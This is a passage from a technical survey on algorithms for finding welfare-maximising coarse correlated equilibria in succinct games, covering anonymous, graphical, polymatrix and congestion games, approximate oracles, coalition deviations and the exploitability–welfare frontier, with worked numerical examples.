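### Why CCE needs no stronger oracle than CE

For CE, there is a price $y_{pij}$ for each player $p$, recommended action $i$ and replacement $j$. At a profile $a$, only the prices with $i=a_p$ count, so the adjusted welfare is

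$$w(a)+\sum_{p,j}y_{p\,a_p\,j}\big[u_p(a)-u_p(j,a_{-p})\big].$$

If we set $y_{pij}=y_{pj}$ for every $i$, this becomes (10). An algorithm that maximises adjusted welfare for CE therefore also does so for CCE, and every class of games with a fast oracle for CE has one for CCE.

This comparison is between the oracles, so it does not quite prove that finding the best CCE is never harder than finding the best CE. There might be a fast way to find the best CE without the oracle, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown leave open whether a fast oracle is necessary as well as sufficient.

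### Grouping the opponents' profiles

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had earlier found a different method, for games in which most details of the others' behaviour don't affect a player's payoff. For each player $p$, they divide the profiles of the other players into classes, so that $p$'s payoff depends only on its own action and the class. They call such a division a reduced form. In a graphical game, for example, two profiles belong to the same class if $p$'s neighbours act the same way in both.

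The mediator then needs far fewer unknowns. Let $x_p(k,i)$ be the probability that player $p$ plays $i$ while the others' profile is in class $k$, and let $u_p(k,i)$ be $p$'s payoff in that case. The incentive constraints (1) become

$$\sum_{k,i}\big[u_p(k,j)-u_p(k,i)\big]\,x_p(k,i)\le 0\qquad\text{for every } p \text{ and } j. \tag{11}$$

(Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use the CE constraints, but the rest of the argument is the same.) Expected welfare is also a weighted sum of these unknowns.

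Each player now has its own table of probabilities, and these tables may contradict each other. In chicken, suppose each driver's table gives probability 1 to "I go and the other stops". Each driver then expects a payoff of 5 and doesn't want to deviate, so the small program reports a welfare of 10. But no profile has welfare above 8, and the best CCE has welfare 20/3.

We therefore must add constraints that force the tables to come from a single joint distribution. In chicken, for example, both tables must give the same probability to the row driver going while the column driver stops. In general, we can assign any number $\gamma_p(k,i)$ to each entry of each table. Exactly one entry per player applies at a given profile. If the $n$ numbers that apply add up to at least zero at every profile, their expected sum must be at least zero under any joint distribution, and so under any consistent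 tables. Conversely, by Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, tables that satisfy all such constraints are consistent.

To check whether a set of numbers gives a valid test, an algorithm must find a profile at which the $n$ numbers add up to less than zero, or establish that there is none. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call this the separation problem and prove that a fast algorithm for it gives a fast algorithm for finding the best equilibrium. Their proof uses one ellipsoid method inside another. The outer one solves the small program, and the inner one searches for a test that the current tables fail.

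Jiang and Leyton-Brown need only one run. When player $p$ deviates to $j$, its new payoff depends only on $j$ and the class of the others' profile, which the deviation does not change. The adjusted welfare (10) is therefore also a sum of $n$ numbers, one per player, each depending only on that player's action and the class. A profile has adjusted welfare above $t$ exactly when the sum over players of $t/n$ minus the player's adjusted payoff is negative, so an algorithm for the separation problem can serve directly as the oracle.

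The adjusted game also has the same reduced form as the original, with different payoffs. So if a class of games includes every choice of payoffs for its reduced forms, a fast algorithm for maximising plain welfare in that class is enough to find the best CE and the best CCE.

### Anonymous games

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others take each action, but not on which others take it. Players may have different payoff functions, and if they all have the same one, the game is symmetric.

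Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 action profiles, but the number of players on the first action can take only 11 values, from zero to ten. To maximise the adjusted welfare, we find the best assignment of players for each of these values. Suppose four players take the first action and six take the second. Any player on the first action then sees three others there and six on the second, whoever they are. Its adjusted payoff is therefore known, and so is that of any player on the second action. We rank the players by how much more they contribute to the adjusted welfare on the first action than on the second, and assign the top four to the first.

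With more actions, ranking is not enough, so Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use minimum-cost flow, the problem of sending goods through a network with limited capacities at the lowest total cost. Fast algorithms for it are well known. Here, each player sends one unit to an action, and each action can receive as many units as the head count allows.

For anonymous games, they also give an explicit linear program that avoids the ellipsoid method. For each head count $h$, it adds an unknown $x(h)$, the probability of $h$. It also adds two kinds of constraint. First, the entries for $h$ in each player's table must sum to $x(h)$. Second, the probabilities of taking action $i$ at head count $h$, summed over players, must equal $x(h)$ times the number of players that $h$ puts on $i$. With 30 players and two actions, this program has 1,831 unknowns, compared with over a billion in (4).

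The mediator first draws a head count and then assigns actions to the players. The tables give the probability with which each player should take each action at that head count. By Birkhoff's theorem on matrices whose rows and columns all sum to one, some lottery over at most $n^2$ assignments achieves these probabilities, and a fast algorithm finds it.

### Graphical games that are close to trees

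In a graphical game, dynamic programming can maximise the adjusted welfare if the graph is simple enough. Suppose the players stand in a line and each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of the players next to it. Starting at one end, we record player 1's adjusted payoff for each combination of actions of players 1 and 2. Then, for each combination of actions of players 2 and 3, we find the action of player 1 that maximises players 1 and 2's total adjusted payoff, and record that total. We continue this way along the line. Each step involves only three players' actions, so if each player has two actions, there are eight combinations per step.

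Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To define it, we cover the graph with overlapping groups of players and arrange the groups in a tree, so that any two neighbours share a group and the groups containing any one player form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes this size smallest. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a square grid's treewidth grows with the length of its side. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden work through the tree of groups from the leaves to the root, recording the best total for each combination of actions of a group's players and their neighbours. This takes polynomial time if the treewidth stays below a fixed number.

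*Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Kakade, Kearns and colleagues, 2003) had already given an explicit linear program for trees. Its unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of actions within each player's neighbourhood. Payoffs and incentive constraints depend only on these probabilities, so if two joint distributions agree on every neighbourhood, they give the same payoffs, and if one is an equilibrium, so is the other. Apart from the incentive constraints, the program only requires the probabilities for different neighbourhoods to agree where the neighbourhoods overlap. A line of 30 players with two actions each needs 232 unknowns. The mediator first draws the actions of the root and its neighbours, then works outwards, drawing each new player's action given those already drawn.

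Agreement on overlaps is not enough if the graph contains a ring. Suppose five players form a ring, each has two actions, and each earns 1 if it differs from both neighbours and 0 otherwise. Every player's table can give probability 1 to differing from both neighbours, with either action equally likely. These tables agree on every overlap and satisfy the incentive constraints, so the program returns a welfare of 5. But in any actual profile at least one pair of neighbours must match, and both earn 0, so the true maximum is 3. The algorithm for bounded treewidth handles this game correctly because its oracle searches only actual profiles.

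### Payoffs that are sums

A reduced form needs about one class for each payoff a player can get, which is too many when payoffs are sums of many terms. Suppose one player interacts with 29 others, who interact with nobody else, and every player has two actions. The graph is a tree, but the central player's payoff table has over a billion entries. If the game is polymatrix, 232 numbers describe it completely.

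Jiang and Leyton-Brown extend the method to this case by grouping the opponents' profiles separately for each two-player game. If $u_{pq}$ is player $p$'s payoff from its game with $q$, then $p$'s adjusted payoff is

$$\sum_q\Big[u_{pq}(a_p,a_q)+\sum_j y_{pj}\big(u_{pq}(a_p,a_q)-u_{pq}(j,a_q)\big)\Big].$$

Each term still depends only on the actions of $p$ and $q$, so the adjusted game is another polymatrix game on the same graph. If the graph is a tree, we can find its best profile by starting from the leaves. For each of its own actions, every player records the best total that the games below it in the tree can produce. The player above combines these records one neighbour at a time, without considering all combinations of its neighbours' actions. (The recursion as printed leaves out the lower player's payoff from its game with the player above. Including both players' payoffs corrects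 it.)

So the best CE of a tree polymatrix game takes polynomial time to find, and by the argument above, so does the best CCE. The same is true of polymatrix games with bounded treewidth.

### Congestion games with one resource each

In a singleton congestion game, every player picks one resource from the same list, and its payoff depends only on that resource and how many players use it. *Fast and Compact*, by Ieong, McGrew and colleagues, introduced these games and showed how to find their best pure Nash equilibria quickly. The games are symmetric, but they take far fewer numbers to describe than general symmetric games. A game with ten players and ten resources takes only 100 numbers to describe, but has 92,378 possible head counts. Going through all head counts is therefore too slow in general.

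Adjusting the payoffs also changes the structure of these games. A player's payoff depends on one resource, but its adjusted payoff depends on every resource it could switch to. Jiang and Leyton-Brown get round this for CCE by giving all players the same prices. If $c_r$ players use resource $r$ and each of them earns $f_r(c_r)$, the adjusted welfare is

$$\tilde w_y(a)=\sum_r\Big[c_r f_r(c_r)\Big(1+\sum_{s\ne r}y_s\Big)-(n-c_r)\,f_r(c_r+1)\,y_r\Big]. \tag{12}$$

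The last term covers the $n-c_r$ players who are not using $r$, each of whom would earn $f_r(c_r+1)$ by joining. Because the expression for each resource depends only on that resource's number of users, we can add the resources one at a time, recording the best total so far for each number of players assigned. With ten players and ten resources, this takes at most 660 steps.

The ellipsoid method might still propose different prices for different players. To prevent this, Jiang and Leyton-Brown rotate the players' roles in each profile that the oracle returns. This gives $n$ profiles that all violate their constraints by the same amount, and they use the average of the $n$ constraints as the cut. The cut is symmetric across players, so if the starting ball is too, every later centre gives all players the same prices.

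The argument does not carry over to CE, because the dual variable for switching to $r$ then depends on the resource $s$ that the mediator recommended. The adjusted welfare therefore contains terms like $c_s\,y_{sr}\,f_r(c_r+1)$, which involve the number of users of two resources at once. For CCE, the dual variable is the same for every $s$, so the terms for the other resources add up to one that depends only on $c_r$, since those resources have $n-c_r$ users in total. Jiang and Leyton-Brown left open the complexity of finding the best CE in these games.

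### A bridge and a side road

Five drivers each choose between a bridge and a side road. The side road always gives a driver a payoff of 4. The bridge gives each driver who takes it 12, 10, 6, 1 or 0, depending on whether one, two, three, four or five drivers take it. In every pure Nash equilibrium, three drivers take the bridge, and welfare is 26. Welfare would be 32 with two drivers on the bridge, but a third would gain 2 by joining them.

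We can find the best CCE by column generation. We rotate the drivers' roles so that everybody is equally likely to be on the bridge, which leaves just six cases:

| Drivers on the bridge | Welfare | Total gain if each of the others joined alone | Adjusted welfare at a price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 6 | 29 |
| 3 | 26 | −6 | 29 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | 10 |
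| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm starts from the Nash equilibrium, where three drivers take the bridge. No incentive constraints bind, so their dual variables are all zero and the oracle maximises welfare alone. It returns the case with two drivers on the bridge, which has welfare 32, compared with 26 at the Nash equilibrium. We add this case and solve the small program again. If two drivers take the bridge with probability $q$ and three do otherwise, the total gain from committing to the bridge is $6q-6(1-q)$. This gain must not be positive, so $q$ can be at most $1/2$. Welfare is highest at $q=1/2$, where it is 29.

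The dual variable for committing to the bridge is now 1/2, and the one for the side road is still zero. No case in the last column has adjusted welfare above 29, so the equilibrium is optimal. Each driver expects 5.8 from the equilibrium, the same as from always taking the bridge and more than the 4 from always taking the side road. Five rotations of each case are enough, so the mediator draws from a list of ten profiles.

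The same method can find the worst CCE by minimising welfare instead. Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest using it to compute the price of anarchy of individual games. In this game, the worst CCE puts three drivers on the bridge with probability 2/3 and four with probability 1/3. Its welfare is 20, so the price of anarchy is $32/20=1.6$.

### Road networks and players with different options

Drivers in a real network choose routes made up of many roads. *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the best CCE when all drivers share a start and destination and the delay on each road is affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the number of users.

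There can be exponentially many routes, so even the incentive constraints are too numerous to list. Castiglioni and colleagues replace them with constraints for individual roads, which together determine the length of the shortest route for a driver who ignores the recommendations. The oracle then has to choose how many drivers use each road. With affine delays, the adjusted cost of a road rises faster and faster as drivers are added. The algorithm can therefore replace the road with $n$ parallel lanes, each for one driver and each with a higher cost than the last, and solve a minimum-cost flow problem. Drivers fill the lowest-cost lanes first, so the costs of the lanes in use add up to the road's adjusted cost.

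Their model also covers a mediator who knows more than the players. In one example, three people travelling from an airport decide whether to follow a navigation app before anyone knows the state of the roads. One of the two roads is usually fast but often under repair. The app sends everyone to that road when it is clear, but when it is under repair, the app sends only one traveller there, chosen at random, and the others to the second road. All three do better following the app than ignoring it. If the roads have only one possible state, the condition for following the app is the definition of a CCE.

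Both restrictions on the network matter. Meyers and Schulz (2008) showed that, with general delay functions, even finding the profile with the lowest total delay is NP-hard when all drivers share a start and destination. Some versions of the problem are hard to approximate within any finite factor.

Finding the best CCE is NP-hard when players have different options, even in singleton congestion games with affine delays. Castiglioni and colleagues prove this by a reduction from satisfiability in which each player may use only some of the resources. The lowest total delay is still easy to find by minimum-cost flow, so the incentive constraints alone make the problem hard. The same was true of the satisfiability game with helpers, but that game was built for the purpose, whereas these are among the simplest congestion games. The method for symmetric players fails because the prices may now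 have to differ between players, which makes the adjusted welfare depend on who uses each resource as well as how many do.

### What the algorithms take as input

All of these algorithms need the number of players, each player's available actions and a complete description of the payoffs. To set up the final linear program, they also compute every player's payoff at each listed profile, and after each possible deviation from it. The form of the description depends on the class:

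| Class of game | Payoff data the algorithm takes as input | Numbers needed for 30 players with two actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Any game, as a full table | every player's payoff at every profile | 32,212,254,720 |
| Anonymous | each player's payoff for each of its actions and each head count of the others | 1,800 |
| Graphical, bounded treewidth | the graph, and each player's payoff for each combination of actions in its neighbourhood | 232 (players in a line) |
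| Tree polymatrix | the tree, and both players' payoffs in each two-player game | 232 |
| Singleton congestion | the payoff of each resource for each number of users | 60 |
| Symmetric network congestion, affine delays | the road network, the start and destination, and two coefficients per road | 4 (two parallel roads) |

If the state of the roads varies, the network algorithm also needs the probability of each state and the coefficients in each.

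The data must cover situations that never occur in the equilibrium, because the oracle has to rule them out. In the bridge game, the best CCE always puts two or three drivers on the bridge, but the mediator also needs to know what a driver would earn there alone. If that payoff were 30 instead of 12, the best CCE would put one driver on the bridge with probability 1/5 and three with probability 4/5, giving a welfare of 30.

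## Approximate algorithms and the trade-off between welfare and stability

The exact methods in the last section need an oracle that finds the profile with the highest deviation-adjusted welfare. In some games finding that profile is too hard, but it is easy to find one whose value is close to the highest. Barman and Ligett give an algorithm that works with an approximate oracle of this kind. It returns an $\varepsilon$-CCE whose welfare is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the efficient CCE.

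### Steering an average

Let $w^*$ be the welfare of the efficient CCE, and suppose for now that we know it. For each action profile $a$, the algorithm uses a vector $r(a)$ with $nm+1$ entries. Each player $p$ and action $j$ has an entry for the player's gain from switching to $j$, $u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(a)$, and the last entry is the welfare shortfall, $w^*-w(a)$. A joint distribution is an efficient CCE exactly when the average of every entry is at most zero. If every average is at most $\varepsilon$, the distribution is an $\varepsilon$-CCE with welfare at least $w^*-\varepsilon$.

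The algorithm builds up a list of profiles whose average vector approaches the negative orthant, the set of vectors with no positive entries. Take any non-negative weights, $y_{pj}$ for the gains and $y_0$ for the shortfall. The weighted sum of the entries is at most zero on average under the efficient CCE, so at least one profile satisfies

$$y\cdot r(a)=y_0w^*-\Big(y_0w(a)+\sum_{p,j}y_{pj}\big[u_p(a)-u_p(j,a_{-p})\big]\Big)\le 0. \tag{13}$$

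This extends a condition that David Blackwell introduced for repeated games with vector payoffs, and which also underlies many no-regret rules. The expression in the large brackets is the deviation-adjusted welfare (10), except that welfare now has a weight too. The profile that maximises it therefore satisfies (13). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start the list with any profile.
2. Average the vectors of all the profiles on the list. Let $y$ consist of the positive entries of this average, with zeros elsewhere.
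3. Ask the oracle for a profile with the highest adjusted welfare at these weights, and add it to the list.
4. After $N$ rounds, return the lottery that picks each entry on the list with equal probability.

To see why this works, add up the vectors instead of averaging them, and let $L_t$ be the length of the positive part of the total after $t$ profiles. Adding the next profile gives

$$L_{t+1}^2\le L_t^2+2t\,y\cdot r(a)+\|r(a)\|^2.$$

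By (13), the middle term is at most zero, so $L_t^2$ grows at most in proportion to $t$, and $L_t$ at most in proportion to $\sqrt t$. The average's distance from the negative orthant is therefore at most proportional to $1/\sqrt t$.

For CE, which has a gain for every pair of actions, Barman and Ligett state that $N=O(n^2m^4/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds are enough. For CCE, the vector is shorter. Each of its $nm$ gains is at most 1 in size and the shortfall is at most $n$, so $(nm+n^2)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds suffice. With ten players, five actions each and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 1.5 million rounds. (The smaller count works for CE too, since each player hears only one recommendation at a given profile, so most of the entries there are zero.)

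In the game of chicken from earlier, the algorithm needs only three profiles. The efficient CCE has welfare 20/3, and we start with both drivers stopping:

| Profile | Row gains by "go" | Column gains by "go" | Row gains by "stop" | Column gains by "stop" | Welfare shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop, stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4/3 |
| stop, go | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| go, stop | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2/3 |
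| **Total** | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

After the first profile, both drivers want to go, so the oracle looks for a profile where going would make them worse off. Two profiles tie, and we take (stop, go). Now only the column driver gains by committing to "go", and the oracle returns (go, stop). The total then has no positive entries, so an even lottery over the three profiles is the efficient CCE.

### When the best welfare is unknown

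Barman and Ligett take $w^*$ as given, but a mediator usually doesn't know it. The mediator can run the algorithm with a target $W$ in place of $w^*$. If some CCE has welfare at least $W$, the argument above still holds and the algorithm succeeds. If the oracle returns a profile that violates (13), the current weights certify that no CCE has welfare at least $W$, by the same duality argument as in (5).

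Each run therefore ends with either an $\varepsilon$-CCE that has welfare at least $W-\varepsilon$ or a proof that $W$ is too high. Welfare lies between 0 and $n$, so a binary search over $W$ finds the best target to within $\varepsilon$ in about $\log_2(n/\varepsilon)$ runs, which is ten runs for ten players and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The final welfare is at most $2\varepsilon$ below $w^*$.

For other goals, only the last entry changes. To help the worst-off player, for example, Barman and Ligett replace the welfare shortfall with $n$ shortfalls, one for each player's payoff.

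### Additive and multiplicative errors

Suppose the oracle returns a profile whose adjusted welfare is within $\alpha$ of the maximum. The product in (13) is then at most $\alpha$ instead of zero. Over $N$ rounds these errors add at most $\alpha N^2$ to $L_N^2$, and so at most $\alpha$ to the squared distance of the average from the negative orthant. We can therefore tolerate an additive error of about $\varepsilon^2/2$ if we double the number of rounds. Barman and Ligett require an error of order $\varepsilon^4/(n^4m^8)$, which is much stricter than necessary.

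Approximation algorithms for hard problems more often guarantee a fraction of the maximum, such as half. Such a guarantee doesn't help here, because adjusted welfare can be negative even when welfare is not. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating. If the weight is 1 on each player's switch to defection and 0 on everything else, adjusted welfare is −2 when both players cooperate, −1 when one does, and 0 when neither does. The maximum is zero, so guaranteeing at least half of it would require an exact answer.

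Adding a constant to make the values non-negative doesn't solve the problem. If we add 2, the values become 0, 1 and 2, and an algorithm that guarantees half the maximum may return a profile where one player cooperates. That profile's true adjusted welfare is −1, so it violates (13). A good multiplicative approximation of welfare therefore doesn't give the mediator a usable oracle, which is consistent with the hardness of approximation in succinct games.

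### Aggregative games

In an aggregative game, a player's payoff depends on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions. In a Cournot market, for example, a firm's profit depends on its own output and the total output. Each action $a_p$ contributes a vector $f_p(a_p)$ of fixed length $k$, and the summary is the sum $S(a)=\sum_p f_p(a_p)$. Player $p$'s payoff is then $v_p(a_p,S(a))$. Barman and Ligett also assume that a small change in the summary changes payoffs only slightly.

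Exact maximisation is NP-hard in these games because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Barman and Ligett avoid this hardness by rounding every contribution to a multiple of a small number $\delta$. The rounding changes adjusted welfare only slightly and leaves polynomially many possible values of the summary, roughly $(nm/\varepsilon)^{O(k)}$.

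They then fix a value $s$ of the summary and look for the best profile that produces it. Once $s$ is fixed, each player's adjusted payoff depends only on its own action. The payoff from switching to $j$ is known as well, because the summary would change to $s-f_p(a_p)+f_p(j)$. A dynamic program goes through the players in order and records, for each possible partial sum $s'$, the highest total adjusted payoff of the first $p$ players if their contributions add up to $s'$:

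$$M(p,s')=\max_{a_p}\big[\tilde v_p(a_p,s)+M\big(p-1,\;s'-f_p(a_p)\big)\big].$$

Here $\tilde v_p(a_p,s)$ is the adjusted payoff. The entry $M(n,s)$ is the best value for this $s$, and the oracle returns the best profile over all values of $s$.

Suppose 60 lorries choose between a bridge and a side road, and the delay on the bridge depends on the total weight it carries. If each lorry weighs up to 40 tonnes and we round weights to whole tonnes, the total is between 0 and 2,400 tonnes. The dynamic program fills in about 350 million entries, whereas checking every profile would involve about $10^{18}$ profiles. The exact algorithms for anonymous games don't apply here, because the delay depends on which lorries take the bridge and not only on how many.

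### A correlator and a deviator

Liu and colleagues study a different problem, in which groups of players may deviate together. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only joint distribution that no single player wants to leave, but both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. No joint distribution withstands all such deviations, so Liu and colleagues look for one that minimises the incentive to deviate. They measure this incentive by the highest average gain per member that any permitted coalition can get by jointly committing to fixed actions.

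If every coalition is a single player, this is the exploitability. Minimising it is NP-hard in succinct games, even though finding a CCE is usually easy. A distribution is a CCE if its exploitability is at most zero, but the minimum can be well below zero. In the three-by-three game at the start, for example, the fair coin toss has an exploitability of −0.3.

The algorithm turns the problem into a zero-sum game. A "correlator" chooses an action profile, and a "deviator" chooses a coalition and the actions its members switch to. The deviator receives the coalition's average gain, and the correlator loses the same amount. If both use no-regret rules, the correlator's average play converges to a solution.

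Both sides have exponentially many options, so rules that store a probability for each option are too slow. Liu and colleagues therefore use *follow the perturbed leader*. In each round, each side adds random noise to the total past payoffs of its options and picks the best one, so the correlator only has to find one good profile per round. The noise prevents abrupt switches between options with similar totals.

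The algorithm does this by dynamic programming over a tree decomposition, the tree of overlapping player groups that defines treewidth. The underlying graph joins two players if their actions both affect some player's payoff, so each player's payoff depends only on the actions within some group. The program combines the groups as in the exact algorithm for graphical games. Drawing noise for every action profile would take too long, so the algorithm draws it for each combination of actions within a group and adds it up across groups.

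With $K$ groups, treewidth $\tau$ and $C$ permitted coalitions, $T$ rounds take time

$$O\big(T\cdot C\cdot K\cdot m^{\tau+1}\big),$$

and the error is of order $K\tau\log m/\sqrt T$, plus a small term for bad luck with the noise. The number of players enters only through $K$ and $C$.

This graph can have a much higher treewidth than the graph of who interacts with whom. If one player plays separate two-player games with 29 others, all 30 affect that player's payoff, so they are all connected to each other and the treewidth is 29. For each payoff term in a polymatrix game, Liu and colleagues add a dummy player with only one action and move the term's payoff to that player. This reduces the treewidth in the example to 2.

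The guarantee is weak for moderate numbers of rounds. For 30 players in a line, each with two actions and a payoff that depends on its neighbours, the published bound guarantees an error of 0.01 only after about two billion rounds. The exact linear program of Kakade and colleagues is small for this line, so it is the better choice if only single players can deviate. The new algorithm is more useful when coalitions can deviate or the graph is not a tree.

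### The cost of treewidth

The running time grows like $m^\tau$, and Liu and colleagues show that the base cannot be smaller if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) holds. Their version of SETH is that no algorithm can decide the satisfiability of every formula with $n$ variables in time $(2-\zeta)^n$ times a polynomial, for any $\zeta>0$.

The reduction starts from the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with $q$ colours so that neighbours differ. Under SETH, no algorithm solves this problem in time $(q-\zeta)^\tau$ times a polynomial. In the corresponding game, each vertex is a player that chooses a colour and always earns 0. Each edge is a player with only one action, and it earns 1 if its two ends have different colours. Each permitted coalition consists of an edge and its two ends. A coalition can always recolour its ends so that its edge earns 1. Therefore, if no coalition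 can gain, every edge must have ends of different colours.

This theorem is about coalitions of three, but the same game shows that finding the efficient CCE is just as hard. No single player can gain by deviating, because vertices always earn 0 and edges have only one action. Every joint distribution is therefore a CCE, and the best one has welfare equal to the number of edges exactly when a valid colouring exists.

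SETH has become less secure since Liu and colleagues published their result in April 2026. In October 2026, algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the related exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which says that satisfiability takes time exponential in $n$ even with three literals per clause. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that the new algorithms take time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for any fixed clause length. This also refutes the original form of SETH, which concerned clauses of fixed length. The version that Liu and colleagues use, which allows clauses of any length, is still open.

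If that version is also refuted, a slightly weaker lower bound may still hold. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ cannot be solved in time $2^{L^{1-\zeta}}$ for any $\zeta>0$. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture, and Brunner and colleagues show that if it is true, no algorithm finds the fewest colours a graph needs in time $2^{O(\tau^{1-\zeta})}$ times a polynomial. Their proof uses three-colouring, so the bound also applies to finding the efficient CCE of the game above.

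The refutation has had no practical effect on running times so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

### The exploitability–welfare frontier

The exploitability–welfare frontier, which we worked out for chicken earlier, shows how much welfare a given tolerance can buy. In symbols, it is

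$$V(\varepsilon)=\max\{\,w(x): x \text{ is an } \varepsilon\text{-CCE}\,\}. \tag{14}$$

One example from Liu and colleagues is this prisoner's dilemma:

| | cooperate | defect |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **defect** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Let $s$ be the probability that both players cooperate and $q$ the probability that exactly one does. Welfare is then $0.4+0.8s+0.6q$. A player who commits to defecting gains 0.4 when both would have cooperated, and 0.2 when it would have been the only one to cooperate. Splitting $q$ equally between the players is best, and each then gains $0.4s+0.1q$, which must be at most $\varepsilon$.

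Raising $q$ adds 6 units of welfare per unit of exploitability, while raising $s$ adds 2. The mediator therefore raises $q$ first, until $q$ reaches 1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. After that, the only way to raise welfare is to replace one-cooperator outcomes with two-cooperator outcomes, which adds 2/3 of a unit of welfare per unit of exploitability.

| Exploitability allowed | Best lottery | Welfare |
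|---|---|---|
| 0 | both defect | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | half the time both defect, otherwise one does | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | one player defects, chosen by a fair coin | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | half the time one player defects, otherwise neither does | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | both cooperate | 1.2 |

The frontier is concave in every game, so each further unit of tolerance adds no more welfare than the one before. This holds because mixing an $\varepsilon_1$-CCE and an $\varepsilon_2$-CCE with equal probability gives a distribution whose exploitability is at most $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)/2$ and whose welfare is the average of theirs. The maximum welfare at tolerance $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)/2$ is therefore at least this average.

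Concavity also guarantees some welfare at every tolerance. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so no player can gain more than 1 by deviating. A mediator who recommends the welfare-maximising profile with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise follows some CCE, therefore produces an $\varepsilon$-CCE. Its welfare is at least $\varepsilon$ times the highest welfare, since the CCE contributes at least zero. This guarantee is weak in the prisoner's dilemma, where at $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 0.12, while the best $\varepsilon$-CCE achieves 1.0.

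The same mixture is useful when the mediator can find a CCE quickly but can only approximate the highest welfare. If a fast algorithm finds a profile with at least half the highest welfare, playing that profile with probability $\varepsilon$ and the CCE otherwise gives an $\varepsilon$-CCE with at least $\varepsilon/2$ times the highest welfare.

The frontier can start steeply, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where tolerating gains of 0.01 nearly doubled welfare. In other games it is flat, because the profile with the highest welfare is already an equilibrium.

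### Computing the frontier

Liu and colleagues compute the frontier with their coalition algorithm, using only two kinds of coalition: each player alone, with weight $\lambda$, and all the players together, with weight $1-\lambda$. The players together can always switch to the profile with the highest welfare, $w_{\max}$, so their average gain is $(w_{\max}-w(x))/n$. The algorithm therefore minimises

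$$\max\Big\{\lambda\cdot\text{exploitability of }x,\;\;(1-\lambda)\,\frac{w_{\max}-w(x)}{n}\Big\}. \tag{15}$$

Raising $\lambda$ makes the distribution more stable but reduces welfare. For each positive tolerance $\varepsilon$, a binary search can find a corresponding $\lambda$ below 1. The search lowers $\lambda$ if the solution's exploitability is within $\varepsilon$ and raises it otherwise.

Suppose the tolerance in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.2. The search starts at $\lambda=1/2$, which gives the lottery where one player defects, with exploitability 0.1. This is within the tolerance, so the search moves to $\lambda=1/4$, where both players cooperate with probability 1/3 and one defects otherwise. Exploitability is exactly 0.2 and welfare is about 1.07.

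Small tolerances require many rounds. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ in the same game, $\lambda$ has to be about 0.9975, so an error in (15) can become an error about 400 times as large in welfare per player. Reducing the error by a factor of 400 takes 160,000 times as many rounds. The method doesn't cover $\varepsilon=0$, because $\lambda$ would have to be 1 whenever the efficient CCE falls short of $w_{\max}$, and (15) would then no longer depend on welfare.

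The exact algorithms from the last section avoid both problems. Allowing exploitability of $\varepsilon$ changes the objective of the dual (5) from $t$ to $t+\varepsilon\sum_{p,j}y_{pj}$ but leaves its constraints unchanged. The same oracle therefore works, and the ellipsoid method finds any point on the frontier exactly, including $V(0)$. The frontier consists of straight segments because each corner of the dual's feasible set gives one line in $\varepsilon$, and $V(\varepsilon)$ is the lowest of these lines.

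### Experiments

Liu and colleagues tested their coalition algorithm on four small games, allowing every possible coalition and weighting them equally. They compared it with four standard no-regret rules, which each player ran independently. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and they repeated the randomised methods with 100 seeds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the coalition algorithm reached welfare of 1.0 with exploitability of 0.1, while the no-regret rules reached welfare of 0.4. The difference comes from the tolerance, since no CCE of the game has welfare above 0.4.

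The stag hunt is a better test of selection, because it has a good and a bad equilibrium. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. All four no-regret rules converged to hunting hares, with welfare of 1, while the coalition algorithm found the stag equilibrium, with welfare of 2. If the other hunter is equally likely to choose either option, hunting hares earns 0.65 on average and hunting a stag earns 0.55, so learners that start from even odds initially move towards the bad equilibrium.

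The other two games were a version of chicken and a road game. In the road game, each of three drivers gets 0.25 on a slow road, or 1, 0.5 or 0 on a fast road that one, two or three of them use. Liu and colleagues report higher welfare for the coalition algorithm in both. The frontier shows how much of the possible improvement requires tolerance:

| Game | Welfare of the efficient CCE | Highest welfare of any profile | Exploitability needed to reach it |
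|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chicken | 5/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Road game | 4/3 | 3/2 | 1/6 |

In the stag hunt and chicken, a mediator can reach the highest welfare without giving anyone a reason to deviate. In the road game, the efficient CCE already achieves 89 per cent of the highest welfare.

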